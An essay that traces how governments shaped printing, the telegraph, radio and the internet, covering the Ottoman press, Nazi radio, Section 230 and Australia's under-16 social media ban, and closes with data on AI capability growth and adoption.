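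Most of the advantage went to ports. Inland cities with an early press grew only slightly faster than other inland cities, and the difference could be due to chance. Ports with a press grew to about four times the size they would have reached without one, judging by the growth of other ports, though this estimate rests on just 16 cities. Dittmar attributes the advantage to printers selling textbooks of commercial arithmetic, beginning in Treviso in 1478, and later manuals of bookkeeping. Merchants in ports could make the most money from these skills, and books were expensive to move. Carrying 21 books from Lyon to Medina del Campo in Spain cost as much as a skilled craftsman earned in 30 days.

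Nobody seems to have planned where the early presses went. Ports were less likely than other cities to get one, and some printers travelled from town to town until they found a backer. A city council that wanted to make its city rich in 1480 could have done well by inviting a printer, but it would have had to guess that arithmetic books would matter more than Bibles.

Rubin used distance from Mainz to ask whether presses helped cities become Protestant. His data record whether each city in central and western Europe had a press by 1500 and whether it was Protestant in 1530, 1560 and 1600. Without any adjustment, press cities were less likely to be Protestant. After he adjusted for features such as population, bishops, universities and distance from the reformers' bases in Wittenberg and Zürich, they were 9.4 percentage points more likely to be Protestant by 1560 and 11 points more likely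 by 1600, with no clear difference in 1530. With distance from Mainz as the instrument, the effects are far larger:

| Year | Increase in the chance that a press city was Protestant |
| --- | --- |
| 1530 | 52.1 percentage points |
| 1560 | 43.6 percentage points |
| 1600 | 28.7 percentage points |

In the abstract of the published version, Rubin (2014) reports the effect more cautiously, as at least 29 points by 1600. He attributes the jump to the Church's early enthusiasm for printing. Presses went to towns where the Church was strong, and those towns were slower to convert, so a simple comparison hides the effect of the press. This explanation is plausible, but the size of the effect depends almost entirely on the instrument. The two studies also disagree about the instrument. Dittmar found that cities nearer Mainz grew faster in the sixteenth century, but Rubin found no such pattern in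 a different sample.

Even if Rubin's largest figure is right, having a press only made a city more likely to become Protestant. Cologne was one of the leading printing cities in Germany and stayed Catholic. In Strasbourg and Ulm, the city councils took charge and brought in preachers who favoured reform. Of the 65 imperial cities, 50 accepted the Reformation, either permanently or for a time. Rubin thinks the effect of early presses faded because politics, the further spread of printing and the Catholic counter-offensive came to matter more.

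How a city organised its printing trade may also have affected the spread of Protestant ideas. Naked Capitalism's *Media, Markets and Institutional Change* (2015), a column by researchers who traced every printing firm in central Europe, reported that cities with more firms on the eve of the Reformation later printed more Protestant material. This held after they adjusted for the amount and type of material each city had printed before. A council that limited the number of printing firms could perhaps keep new doctrines out for longer, though cities with many firms may have been more open to new ideas anyway.

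### Who made print reliable

Historians also disagree about how much of print culture came from the machine itself. Elizabeth Eisenstein gave the classic account in *The Printing Press as an Agent of Change* (1979). Scribes added new mistakes every time they copied a book, so texts became less accurate over time. A printer issued hundreds of copies at once, so scholars in Kraków and Paris could discuss the same page and notice the same error. They could then write to the printer, who could correct it in the next edition. Eisenstein called this stability of printed texts "fixity" and thought modern science depended on it.

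Adrian Johns replied in *The Nature of the Book* (1998) that early readers had no such confidence in print. Printers pirated each other's books, changed them without permission and made mistakes. In 1631 the king's printers in London published a Bible that left the word "not" out of the commandment against adultery. In 1712 Isaac Newton and Edmond Halley published John Flamsteed's star catalogue against his wishes, and Flamsteed later burned most of the copies. According to Johns, people learned to trust print because they created ways to make it trustworthy. In London the Stationers' Company, the printers' and booksellers' guild, kept a register of who owned each title and searched workshops for illegal editions. Readers also learned to judge a book by its printer's reputation.

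This dispute bears on collective agency. If the press itself makes print reliable, a society only has to let presses in and wait. If people have to make print reliable, two societies with identical presses can end up with very different kinds of print, depending on what their guilds, courts and readers do.

The early history of Ottoman printing supports Johns. When the empire's chief religious authority approved a press in 1727, he also assigned three judges to check the accuracy of its books and the head of a Sufi lodge to oversee the proofreading. *Reconsidering the Role of Ulema and Scribal Actors in the Ottoman Transition* (Başaran, 2023) describes how religious scholars and calligraphers brought the skills of the manuscript trade to printing. The two trades also overlapped in Europe, where printed books looked much like manuscripts until about 1500 and were prepared in much the same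 way.

But Eisenstein was right that the press made such effort worthwhile. Correcting a manuscript helps only its owner and anyone who copies from it, while correcting a page of type improves every copy printed from it afterward. Johns had shown that people kept copying books by hand for well over a century after Gutenberg, but Rubin answers that the Reformation depended on how fast a press could reproduce a text. Pamphlets insulting the pope didn't need to be accurate. Speed and low cost came more or less directly from the machine, and were available to friends and enemies of the Church alike. Reliability took longer and required institutions, so societies had more say over it.

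### The Ottoman delay

The Ottoman Empire looks like a great power that refused printing for centuries. Jewish refugees from Spain and Portugal opened a Hebrew press in Constantinople in 1493, and Armenians had their own press there in the 1560s. Christians in Aleppo printed in Arabic from 1706. But no Muslim press operated in the capital until İbrahim Müteferrika, a convert to Islam, got permission to print in 1727. His first book appeared in 1729, almost 280 years after Gutenberg began.

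Coşgel, Miceli and Rubin (2012), in *The political economy of mass printing*, explained the delay by the sultans' need for legitimacy. Religious scholars taught people that the sultan had a right to rule, which made it cheaper to collect taxes. The scholars' authority depended on passing on knowledge in person. A student gained the authority to teach a text only after reading it aloud to a teacher and explaining it. Printed books would have let people learn without the scholars, whose support would then have been worth less to the sultan.

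The explanation has a simple mathematical form:

ruler's revenue = β₀ × S₀ × θ × e^(γθ)

Here S₀ is what the economy produces without the new technology, and β₀ sets the share that the ruler can collect. θ measures how much use of the technology the ruler allows, from 1 (none) to a maximum (complete freedom). γ is the technology's effect on the ruler's legitimacy, and is negative if the technology undermines it. More use raises production, but it also shrinks the ruler's share when γ is negative.

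Suppose complete freedom would double production, so that the maximum θ is 2. If γ is −0.4, the ruler gains by allowing everything. If γ is −0.8, complete freedom would cut his revenue by about a tenth despite doubling production, and he does best by setting θ at 1.25, which raises production by only a quarter. If γ is below −1, he does best to suppress the technology altogether. A ruler can therefore have good reason to refuse a technology that would make his subjects much richer.

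This account explains why the Ottomans eagerly adopted gunpowder weapons, which strengthened the army that kept the sultan in power. It also explains why they allowed Hebrew and Armenian presses, which didn't threaten the Muslim scholars. Officials could also enforce a rule about scripts more easily than one about particular titles. Coşgel and colleagues argue that European rulers had less to lose from printing because they had begun to rely on other sources of legitimacy more than a century before Gutenberg. The sultans permitted Arabic-script printing in the capital only after local notables, who commanded loyalty through land and family, had become more important to their rule.

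The theory assumes that the sultans restricted printing, but historians now doubt the best-known evidence for this. Many books state that Bayezid II banned it in the 1480s on pain of death and that Selim I renewed the ban in 1515. *Did Ottoman Sultans Ban Print?* (Schwartz, 2017) traced the story through early modern European writers and the later historians who repeated it. According to Blair (2023), the story led back to André Thevet, a French traveller who knew no Arabic and published the claim in 1584 without any evidence. Schwartz could confirm only two sultans' decrees about printing, and neither was a ban. One, from 1588, protected European booksellers who imported Arabic books, and the other gave Müteferrika his permission. Count Marsigli, who had lived among Ottoman soldiers as a prisoner and spoke their language, denied in the late seventeenth century that any prohibition existed.

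Leber, in *Dealing with Printing in Sixteenth-Century Constantinople*, adds that Thevet dated the first ban to 1483, the same year Bayezid accepted a printed geography book from Florence as a gift. Ten years later the Hebrew press opened without special permission. Leber thinks that few Ottoman Muslims wanted printed books in the sixteenth century and that imports could satisfy those who did.

Coşgel and colleagues knew that the old decrees were doubtful, but still inferred a severe restriction because Müteferrika asked for permission and the decree granting it promised that printing would be "unveiled like a bride and will not again be hidden". This evidence is weak. Müteferrika printed the decree in his first book, apparently to promote his press, and its ornate language doesn't prove that an earlier law existed. Low demand would also explain why nobody had opened such a press before.

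The terms of the permission are better evidence for the theory. Müteferrika was not allowed to print works on Islamic law, the sayings of the Prophet, theology or the interpretation of the Qur'an. These were the scholars' own subjects, and religious books were also the best sellers of the empire's Jewish and Armenian presses. The ban looks like the model's case in which the ruler allows only uses that do him no harm. But it may also have reflected sincere religious scruples, and it is evidence of what the state feared in 1727 rather than in 1485.

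What happened next gives some support to the low-demand explanation. Müteferrika printed only 17 works, mostly in runs of about 500 copies. Sabev (2019) describes the press as a private venture that officials supported but did not start. In his decree, the sultan expected books to become numerous, yet Ayalon, in *The Arabic Print Revolution*, dates the real beginning of printing in the Turkish- and Arabic-speaking parts of the empire to the nineteenth century. Schwartz, in *Meaningful Mediums*, identifies Cairo as the first Ottoman city with a lasting print culture. The government began printing there in the 1820s, and private firms followed in the 1850s. Permission alone clearly wasn't enough to establish printing. But Müteferrika's press could not print the most popular books, so its small output is weak evidence that people wanted few books.

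So the Ottoman case is weaker evidence of refusal than most accounts suggest, but it is better evidence that a large and powerful state could go without widespread printing for centuries, whether by choice or not. Dafoe's argument about competition helps explain this. An army without guns soon lost to one that had them, while a country with few printed books fell behind slowly and in ways that were hard to see. Broadstreet's *Ottoman Governance and Development* links the late spread of presses to less education in parts of Europe that the empire had ruled. This harm was serious, but it would not have alarmed a sultan in 1550.

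### What censors could stop

The best-documented ban on all printing came from Francis I of France, a Christian king. In January 1535, after Protestants had put up posters against the Mass in Paris and other towns, he forbade anyone to print any book, on pain of hanging. The Paris law court resisted, and he suspended the order about six weeks later. Too many people, including his own officials and the Church, already depended on printers. Opposition had been more effective before printing took hold. Coşgel and colleagues report that the scribes' guild in Paris kept presses out of the city for 20 years.

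Censors had more success against particular ideas, especially when they used violence. The Habsburgs burned nearly 2,000 Protestants between 1523 and 1555, and Spain and Italy remained Catholic. Many Austrian cities that had turned Protestant by 1560 later became Catholic again. These results lasted, and people living there in 1600 would not have thought censorship had failed.

Censorship rarely destroyed a book, because a printer in another country could make more copies. Galileo's *Dialogue*, which defended the view that the Earth moves round the Sun, came out in Florence in 1632. The Inquisition banned it the next year, and it stayed on the Index until 1835. But by 1635 a Latin translation was on sale in Strasbourg, where scholars from all over Europe could buy it. Books could escape censorship largely because Europe was politically divided. A censor with authority over the whole continent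 would have had a far better chance of suppressing them, which is a reason not to assume that information always escapes control.

England's licensing system ended partly by accident. Under the Licensing Act of 1662, officials had to approve books before publication, and the Stationers' Company helped enforce the rules in return for control of the trade. The House of Commons let the act lapse in 1695, mostly for practical reasons. Members disliked the company's monopoly, the delays to imported books and the searches of private houses. Parliament never voted for a free press, and several later attempts to revive licensing failed because members couldn't agree on a replacement. Newspapers multiplied within a few years, and London had a daily paper by 1702.

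The weekly newspaper began as a business convenience that no government had asked for. Johann Carolus of Strasbourg sold handwritten newsletters to rich subscribers, and in 1605 he started printing them because copying by hand took too long.

Copyright was much more deliberate. When licensing lapsed, booksellers also lost some of their legal protection against pirates, and they spent years asking Parliament to restore it. When pleas for their own trade failed, they argued that authors needed protection. The Statute of Anne gave authors the right to control the printing of a new book for 14 years, and for another 14 if they were still alive. It protected books already in print for 21 years. The booksellers had hoped for a permanent right, and many kept acting as though they had one. The House of Lords ruled against them in 1774, 64 years after Parliament set the limit.

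## How the telegraph, radio and the internet were absorbed

The sociologist Paul Starr uses the term "constitutive choices" for decisions that settle who owns a medium, who can use it and who controls what it carries. In *The Creation of the Media* (2004), a history of communications that ends in 1941, he argued that states make a few such choices early in the life of a medium and that later generations inherit the results. England's copyright law of 1710, for example, governed authors and printers long after the booksellers who lobbied for it were dead.

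In *Creation of the Media*, a review of Starr's book, Heim quotes Starr's three kinds of constitutive choice: general legal rules on matters such as free expression and intellectual property, the design of networks and industries, and the institutions that support education and research. The people who make these choices often don't realise how much they are deciding. Heim's example is the American Post Office, which carried newspapers cheaply and so became the way a scattered population followed national politics. Its creators did not appreciate this at the time. In a WNYC Studios interview, also titled *Creation of the Media*, Starr added that Britain and France taxed newspapers heavily while the United States subsidised them.

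A reviewer in Christianity Today criticized the general idea as one nobody could disagree with. It becomes worth testing if it means that government decisions led countries with the same machines to develop lastingly different systems.

### Private and public telegraphs

In 1843 Congress gave Samuel Morse $30,000 to build an experimental telegraph line between Baltimore and Washington. Morse later tried and failed to sell his patent to the government, so his business manager sold the rights piecemeal to regional investors (Nonnenmacher, *History of the U.S. Telegraph Industry*). By 1851 the country had 75 telegraph companies. Four of them competed between New York and Buffalo, where prices fell by more than half. But a message from Boston to St Louis might cross the lines of five firms, and if it arrived garbled, none of them took responsibility. Mergers reduced this problem but ended most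 of the competition. After absorbing its last two large rivals in 1866, Western Union held more than 90 percent of the market.

Britain also began with private companies. Merchants and newspapers complained that they charged too much, were slow and left many towns without an office. In 1868 Parliament authorised the Post Office to buy out the companies, and UK Parliament's *The Telegraph Act, 1868* gave the aim as a "cheaper, more widely extended, and more expeditious" system. The Post Office took over about 30 companies on 28 January 1870. According to Grace's Guide's *Postal Telegraphs*, their owners received stock worth almost £11 million, about twenty times the network's annual revenue.

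The British sent 6.8 million telegrams in 1869. Hugo Meyer's *The British State Telegraphs* (1907) gives 79.4 million for 1895–96 and 92.5 million for 1902–03. Western Union's traffic grew from 5.8 million messages in 1867 to 63.2 million in 1900, in a country with nearly twice as many people. By the end of the century the British were sending roughly twice as many telegrams per person as Americans, even after allowing for Western Union's smaller rival. A short British telegram cost sixpence, or about 12 cents, while Western Union charged 30 cents on average. American messages travelled further, but 30 to 40 percent of Western Union's revenue was profit.

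Britain's choice of cheap telegrams led to a worse telephone service. David Hochfelder (2000) found in *A Comparison of the Postal Telegraph Movement* that the British sixpenny telegram service soon ran a large deficit and held back the telephone. The Post Office had a telegraph business to protect, and in 1880 a court decided that a telephone counted as a telegraph under the 1869 law that gave the Post Office its monopoly. Private telephone companies then needed the Post Office's permission to operate. In the United States, Western Union turned down a chance to buy Alexander Graham Bell's patent for $100,000, and it had no such power over later telephone companies. Hundreds of small firms and cooperatives built telephone lines there around 1900, and telephones spread faster than in Europe.

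Americans' choice of a private telegraph monopoly is harder to date. Congress declined to buy the telegraph patent in the 1840s, when nobody knew what it would be worth, and Western Union's lobbyists later blocked almost every bill to regulate the company or create a public competitor. Hochfelder credits the reformers' campaign with pushing Western Union to improve its service. The average price of a message fell from $1.09 in 1867 to 30 cents in 1900, although American prices in general also fell by about 40 percent.

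Both countries ended up with one dominant network, largely because a single network was cheaper to run and more reliable. Politics determined who owned it. Ownership also affected the news, because Western Union had a partnership with the Associated Press, which a few newspapers controlled. Starr argues that the two together helped decide the 1876 presidential election, but that election was won by a single electoral vote, so many other things could also have decided it.

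### Three ways to run radio

Governments had to act sooner on radio, because two stations on the same frequency interfere with each other. The United States had licensed transmitters since 1912, under a law written mainly for ships and amateurs. In 1926 a court ruled that this law did not let Herbert Hoover, the Secretary of Commerce, hold a station to its assigned frequency. Stations began changing frequencies and raising their power as they liked, and listeners heard overlapping broadcasts.

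Congress responded with the Radio Act of February 1927, which left stations in private hands but treated the airwaves as public. A new commission issued temporary licences to stations that served the "public interest, convenience, or necessity", and the act forbade the commission to censor programmes. In 1928 the commission gave most of the best frequencies to commercial stations, and many college stations closed. *300 year old liberal media* (Kennedy, 2005) reports that Starr saw an early bias towards commercial stations in American policy. By the end of the decade two networks, NBC and CBS, dominated radio. The government later made NBC sell one of its networks, which became ABC.

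Britain, also a democracy, organized radio in nearly the opposite way to the United States. Nobody could transmit there without the Post Office's permission. After watching American stations interfere with each other, officials licensed a single broadcaster in 1922, which radio manufacturers owned and listeners funded through an annual fee. This company became the British Broadcasting Corporation, a public body with a royal charter and no advertising, on 1 January 1927, seven weeks before the American act became law.

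The BBC's independence had limits. During the General Strike of 1926, its managers refused airtime to the leader of the Labour Party and delayed an appeal for peace by the Archbishop of Canterbury, partly because they feared the government would otherwise take over the company.

German radio had closer ties to the state. The national post office and private investors set up nine regional companies in 1923 and 1924, which got their political news from an agency in which the government soon took a majority stake. A 1926 regulation banned political content. The government reversed this policy in 1929, when the Nazis and other right-wing parties organised a referendum against Germany's war reparations. From then on the stations carried political news that favoured the government and gave the Nazis and Communists almost no airtime. In the second half of 1932 the government put all the regional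 companies under the Interior Ministry, so Adolf Hitler took over a centralised system when he became chancellor on 30 January 1933.

### The same transmitters under two governments

Britain, Germany and the United States differed in too many ways for a comparison between them to isolate the effect of radio policy. *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany* (Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2015) avoids this problem by studying one country, where control of the programmes changed while the transmitters stayed largely the same. Nazi politicians spoke on German radio only four times between 1923 and Hitler's appointment as chancellor. In the five weeks before the March 1933 election they spoke 28 times, and Hitler, who had never been on the air before, gave 16 of those speeches.

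Adena and colleagues predicted radio signal strength in each of about 950 districts from the location, frequency and power of every transmitter, using a model of how radio waves cross terrain. They then estimated how many households would subscribe at each strength. The relationship is S-shaped. Below one threshold, a better signal brings almost no new listeners because reception is still too poor, and above a second, everyone can already hear well.

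Next they compared changes in the Nazi vote between districts with better and worse reception. They adjusted for population, religion, occupations, unemployment, distance from the nearest large city, and how each district had voted in 1924, before most people could listen. For the three elections of 1930 and 1932, they also tracked the same districts as reception improved, which removes the influence of any district characteristic that stayed constant.

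| | September 1930 | March 1933 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whom the programmes favoured | The Weimar government | The Nazis |
| Effect on the change in the Nazi vote of 8.2 percentage points more predicted subscribers | −1.8 points | +1.0 point |
| Actual Nazi vote | 18.2% | 43.9% |
| Estimated Nazi vote without radio | 22.3% | 41.0% |

The 8.2 points are one standard deviation, a typical difference between districts. Following the same districts over time gave a similar result for 1930 to 1932, a 1.9-point fall in the Nazi vote.

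Radio was not the main reason for the Nazis' rise. Their share of the vote grew from 2.6 percent in 1928 to more than 18 percent in 1930, even though radio broadcasts were against them. But a few points can matter in a close election. In March 1933 the Nazis and their Nationalist allies together won just under 52 percent. If the Nazis had won 2.9 points less, the two parties would have fallen short of a majority, unless the lost votes had gone to the Nationalists.

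The republic's broadcasts seem to have been more persuasive than Hitler's. Of the listeners who could have been swayed, the 1930 broadcasts persuaded about 37 percent not to vote for an extremist party, while the 1933 broadcasts persuaded about 10 percent to vote Nazi. Both estimates assume that each subscription reached four voters. Adena and colleagues warn against reading much into this gap. The Nazi campaign lasted only five weeks and was aimed at poor workers, who seldom owned a radio. Putting voters off a party is also easier than winning them over.

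The study's main weakness is that engineers put transmitters where they would reach the most people, so districts with good reception were more urban. Germany is also too flat for hills alone to provide a natural experiment. Several checks make the result more credible. Reception had no significant effect on the Nazi vote in 1928, when radio was still apolitical. Of 120 tests on the elections of 1920 to 1928, only four were significant at the 5 percent level, fewer than the six or so expected by chance. The effect also changes direction between 1930 and 1933 regardless of which year's map of signal strength is used.

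Any other explanation would therefore have to account for why places with good radio reception resisted the Nazis in 1930 and swung towards them in early 1933. Nazi violence and the arrests of Communist leaders could have contributed if they were more severe in those places, but adjusting for city size and location should remove some of that effect. The evidence from the 1932 presidential election is weaker because only one of the four estimates was statistically significant, though all four pointed in the expected direction.

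The effects were worse in the second half of the 1930s, when a signal one standard deviation stronger was associated with 21 percent more deportations of Jews from a city and 22 percent more antisemitic letters to the newspaper *Der Stürmer*. The count covers only deportations before 1942, most of which still began with a denunciation by a neighbour or local official. The effects were about three times as large in cities where mobs had attacked Jews during the Black Death in the fourteenth century. In cities that had a Jewish community at that time but no such attack, a stronger signal was associated with 28 percent fewer deportations and 45 percent fewer letters. Listeners there apparently distrusted the propaganda and thought worse of the regime because of it.

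Adena and colleagues conclude that keeping extremists off the air can protect a young democracy. Their results support this for 1930, but they also show why the method is dangerous. The Weimar government kept the Nazis off the radio by deciding who could speak, and whoever led the government inherited that power. An American president would have had to win over or coerce two networks and about six hundred stations to take control of radio as Hitler did in February 1933. A more decentralized German system would probably have hindered the Nazis less in 1930, but it would also have been less useful to them in 1933.

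### A law for bulletin boards

*How Neoliberal Policy Shaped the Internet* (Starr, 2019) extends the argument to the present. The American defence department paid for the internet's forerunner, ARPANET. When someone proposed a similar network in 1964, an executive at the telephone monopoly AT&T swore the company would not help create its own competitor. Federal decisions in 1956 and 1968 loosened AT&T's control over what people could attach to their telephone lines, which later let them connect computers through modems. *The Creation of the Media*, Weiser's review of Starr's book, also traces the internet's openness to regulators' decisions about telephone lines.

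Around 1990 it was still not obvious that the internet would prevail over its commercial rivals. CompuServe, America Online and Prodigy sold access to closed networks with their own news, email and rules. America Online, for example, allowed no more than 23 people in a forum. On the internet, users made such decisions themselves, and in the early 1990s the government opened it to business. Many people later credited the internet's success to the market alone.

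The most important early rule for online speech came in 1996. In 1995, a New York court had held that Prodigy could be liable for a user's defamatory post because the company screened what people wrote. The ruling made it safer for companies to screen nothing, so two members of Congress, Christopher Cox and Ron Wyden, wrote a bill to remove that incentive. Cox recalls in *Section 230* that they meant it as an alternative to the Communications Decency Act, which tried to keep pornography away from children by punishing those who sent it. Congress passed both together. The Supreme Court struck down the main restrictions on indecency in 1997, but the Cox–Wyden measure survived as Section 230. It protects websites from most lawsuits over what their users post and lets them remove posts they find objectionable.

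Section 230 was written with bulletin boards in mind, eight years before Facebook existed, and it became the legal foundation of companies with billions of users. *Platform Federalism* (Monteiro, 2026) argues that Congress wanted users to be in control and did not intend to concentrate so much power in a few platforms. *The Future of Online Expression and Innovation* (Inserra, 2026) defends the law because it helped millions of people speak and organise online. These views are compatible, because Section 230 made it possible to host strangers' posts without ruinous lawsuits, and in the following decades a handful of companies came to host most of them.

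Starr blames this concentration on government inaction. American authorities let Facebook buy its potential rivals Instagram and WhatsApp, and as of 2019 Congress had passed no general law on consumer privacy online. Starr thinks the internet might have developed differently in an earlier period, when governments relied more on antitrust law, regulation and public ownership.

### Europe and Australia intervene

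The European Union adopted the Digital Services Act in 2022. It requires platforms to give users a way to report illegal content and to explain why they remove posts. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also assess each year how their services might harm children, elections or public health, and let outside auditors check their work. Fines can reach 6 percent of a company's worldwide turnover. The European Commission issued the first fine, €120 million against X, in December 2025.

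The act mostly regulates how platforms manage their risks. It keeps a rule from 2000 that protects them from liability for illegal posts they don't know about, so Europe too has only partly revised an early choice.

Australia went further with a law that requires major platforms to take reasonable steps to keep children under 16 from having accounts. It took effect on 10 December 2025. The first results from the country's online safety regulator, in Xinhua's *Social media use among Australian under-16s falling since ban implemented* (2026), compare that month with March 2026:

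| Australians under 16 | December 2025 | March 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Had a social media account | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Used social media, with or without an account | 85.9% | 81.5% |

These figures come from a two-year study of more than 4,000 people, according to The News International's *Most Australian teens still active on social media despite ban* (2026). Deccan Chronicle's *8 in 10 Australian Teens Still on Social Media* (2026) reported statistically significant falls in account ownership on YouTube, Snapchat and TikTok.

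Headlines mostly used the second row of the table, which makes the law look less effective than it was. The law restricts accounts, so a child who watches a video without logging in doesn't break it. Account ownership fell by about a fifth in three months, which is a real change but far from what the law requires. Most children who had an account before the ban still had one or had opened another. Part of the fall may be seasonal, because Australian children start their summer holidays in December and are back at school in March.

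In a smaller study in the British Medical Journal, researchers at the University of Newcastle in Australia followed 408 people aged 12 to 17 from before the ban until three months after it began, according to Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026). Daily use stayed level among those aged 12 and 13, fell slightly at 14 and 15, and rose among those over 16, whom the ban does not cover. If the end of the holidays had caused the fall, the oldest group should have cut back too. The difference is consistent with the ban having a small effect on 14- and 15-year-olds, but the sample is too small to say much more.

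The Newcastle researchers also explain how children got round the law. About a third had met no age check. Many checks only asked users for their age, and others estimated it from a photograph. Depending on the platform, 15 to 19 percent of the adolescents used a fake account, and 9 to 29 percent used someone else's.

The Queenslander's *‘I went from 15 to 53’* (2026) reported that most Australians under 16 were still on social media a year after the country's ban for their age group began. CNA's *Australia's social media ban turns one, but most teens are still online* (2026) reports that the government accuses platforms of deliberately complying slowly to discourage other countries from passing similar laws. Britain, France and several others are already preparing such laws. Australia's regulator has been investigating five platforms since March 2026, and the government plans to double the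 maximum fine to 99 million Australian dollars. These figures don't measure whether children sleep better or feel less anxious, which was the reason for the ban.

### How long the rules took

Response times depend heavily on what counts as mass use and what counts as a rule. In the table below, mass use begins when about a fifth of households have a radio, or about a fifth of people visit social networks. Few households sent telegrams regularly, so mass use of the telegraph begins at one telegram a year for every five people. A binding rule is the first national or EU-wide law or licence that gave a public authority general power over how the industry served its users, dated by its adoption. Laws about one kind of content, such as a 2015 Australian law on the online bullying of children, don't count.

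| Medium | Mass use (approximate) | First binding rule | Years between |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Telegraph, Britain | 1868 | 1868, Telegraph Act | 0 |
| Telegraph, United States | 1870 | 1910, federal control of rates | 40 |
| Radio, Germany | 1930 | 1923, post office control | −7 |
| Radio, Britain | 1926 | 1922, first broadcasting licence | −4 |
| Radio, United States | 1927 | 1927, Radio Act | 0 |
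| Social media, European Union | 2008 | 2022, Digital Services Act | 14 |

A lower threshold of a tenth would add a few years to most of the gaps. The order would stay much the same.

Governments were slowest to respond to the telegraph, one of the oldest of these technologies, so the newness of a medium does not by itself explain slow regulation. Western Union had strong reasons to oppose regulation and enough influence in Congress to prevent it for decades. In Germany and Britain, post offices could license radio transmitters before anyone had thought of broadcasting to the public. American broadcasters wanted regulation because interference was ruining their business. Social media companies had no such reason to ask for rules, since the harm fell on their users and on people outside the industry, and Section 230 blocked many of the lawsuits that might otherwise have put pressure on them.

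The table also leaves out the time between passing a rule and making it work. Australia's minimum age for social media took effect about 17 years after the platforms came into mass use, and a year later most of the children it was meant to keep off them were still on them. The full adaptation lag is therefore longer than 17 years.

### Choosing how to use a technology, and whether to build it

All of this history is consistent with Barnett and colleagues' view that the course of technology is already set. None of these countries turned down the telegraph, radio or the internet, and it is hard to imagine any could have done so for long. Their choices concerned ownership, prices and permitted uses. These cases offer no evidence that a society can collectively refuse a technology altogether.

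Some of the choices affected what people built, and when. British policy held back the telephone. Starr's most extreme example is the Soviet Union, which invested in loudspeakers instead of telephones because it wanted citizens to hear the state more than it wanted them to talk to each other. The United States used defence money to build a computer network that its telephone monopoly didn't want. These choices changed which technologies people used, at least for some decades.

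The German case is a close and alarming precedent for AI if most of the harm comes from who controls AI systems and what they use them for. But a history of choices about how to use a technology is little help if the danger comes from building a superintelligence at all, as Yudkowsky and Soares believe.

Starr's choice of countries is also a problem, because someone who looks for countries that handled a technology differently will find them and may then overestimate how much room for choice there was. Most of continental Europe ran its telegraphs as a state service, and British reformers held up Belgium and Switzerland as models. The American system was the exception. Comparing ten European countries would have shown much more agreement than comparing Britain with the United States.

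Some of the differences between countries also faded. Britain allowed commercial television in 1955 and commercial local radio in 1973, the United States began funding public broadcasting in 1967, and West Germany admitted private broadcasters in 1984. Starr himself notes in his essay that a few companies came to dominate the telegraph, the telephone, radio and the internet in turn. Network economics seem a likelier explanation for this than four separate political decisions, because a network becomes more valuable to each user as it grows.

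There is evidence that each country's political culture did not determine its early choices. Americans kept the telegraph private, but they ran the mail as a public service and even used it to subsidise the press, so their culture did not necessarily rule out a public telegraph in the 1840s. The German study is better evidence because it doesn't rely on comparing countries. The culture of a German district could hardly have changed between November 1932 and March 1933, but the effect of its radio signal on the Nazi vote did. However, few changes of control are as complete as Germany's, and even there the estimated effect on the national vote was about three percentage points.

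## Whether AI moves faster than institutions can respond

Parliament voted to buy the telegraph in 1868, and the technology was much the same when the Post Office took it over in 1870. Legislators who spend two years on an AI law can't expect AI to change so little. How much this matters depends on whether someone is thinking of how fast AI models gain abilities, how fast people and firms start using them, or how fast governments pass laws. People who fear that AI is too fast usually cite the speed at which models gain abilities, while Narayanan and Kapoor base most of their case for calm on the speed of adoption.

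### How quickly capability grows

The best-known measure of AI capability comes from METR, the evaluation group that studied Anthropic's progress. METR pays experienced programmers, machine-learning engineers and security specialists to do a set of tasks, and records how long they take. It then gives the same tasks to an AI agent and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. The 50 percent time horizon is the task length, in human time, at which the curve predicts the agent will succeed half the time. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that this measures difficulty. A two-hour horizon doesn't mean that an agent can work alone for two hours, and when agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people do.

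In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), a revision from January, the horizon of the first version of GPT-4 is about three and a half minutes. That of Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in late 2025, is five hours and 20 minutes. The speed of growth depends on which models the trend covers:

| Models released | Doubling time of the horizon |
| --- | --- |
| Since 2019 | 196 days (about 6.5 months) |
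| Since 2023 | 131 days (about 4.3 months) |
| Since 2024 | 89 days (about 2.9 months) |

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measure in November with longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. A rough check gives a similar rate of about four months per doubling. Going from Opus 4.5's horizon to a 40-hour week takes 2.9 doublings, and a little under a year separates Opus 4.5 from the November update. The check can't be exact because the two sets of tasks differ.

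The horizons are much less certain than their growth. In the January version, only 31 of the 228 tasks took people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of those. The plausible range for Opus 4.5's horizon ran from under three hours to more than twelve. ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, treating the human times as uncertain. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every rerun, but a systematic error in the human times could make every horizon too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. He couldn't test whether METR had given its harder tasks to more skilled people, which could also change the doubling time.

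The same proportional increase in time horizon can also be harder to achieve at some lengths than at others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains. Models made the easier gain in 2023 and 2024, which may have made progress in those years look faster than it was. But their horizons have since grown from one hour to about 40 with no obvious slowdown, even though difficulty rises steadily with task length in that range.

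Nearly all of METR's original tasks had answers a computer could check. The November update included some that depend on judgment, and AI did badly on them. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

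### How quickly people take it up

AI has reached ordinary users faster than computers or the internet did. *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025* (Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming, 2025) found that 54.6 percent of American adults under 65 used generative AI in August 2025, less than three years after ChatGPT came out. About 20 percent of adults used a personal computer three years after the first mass-market model came out, and about 30 percent used the internet three years after it opened to commercial traffic.

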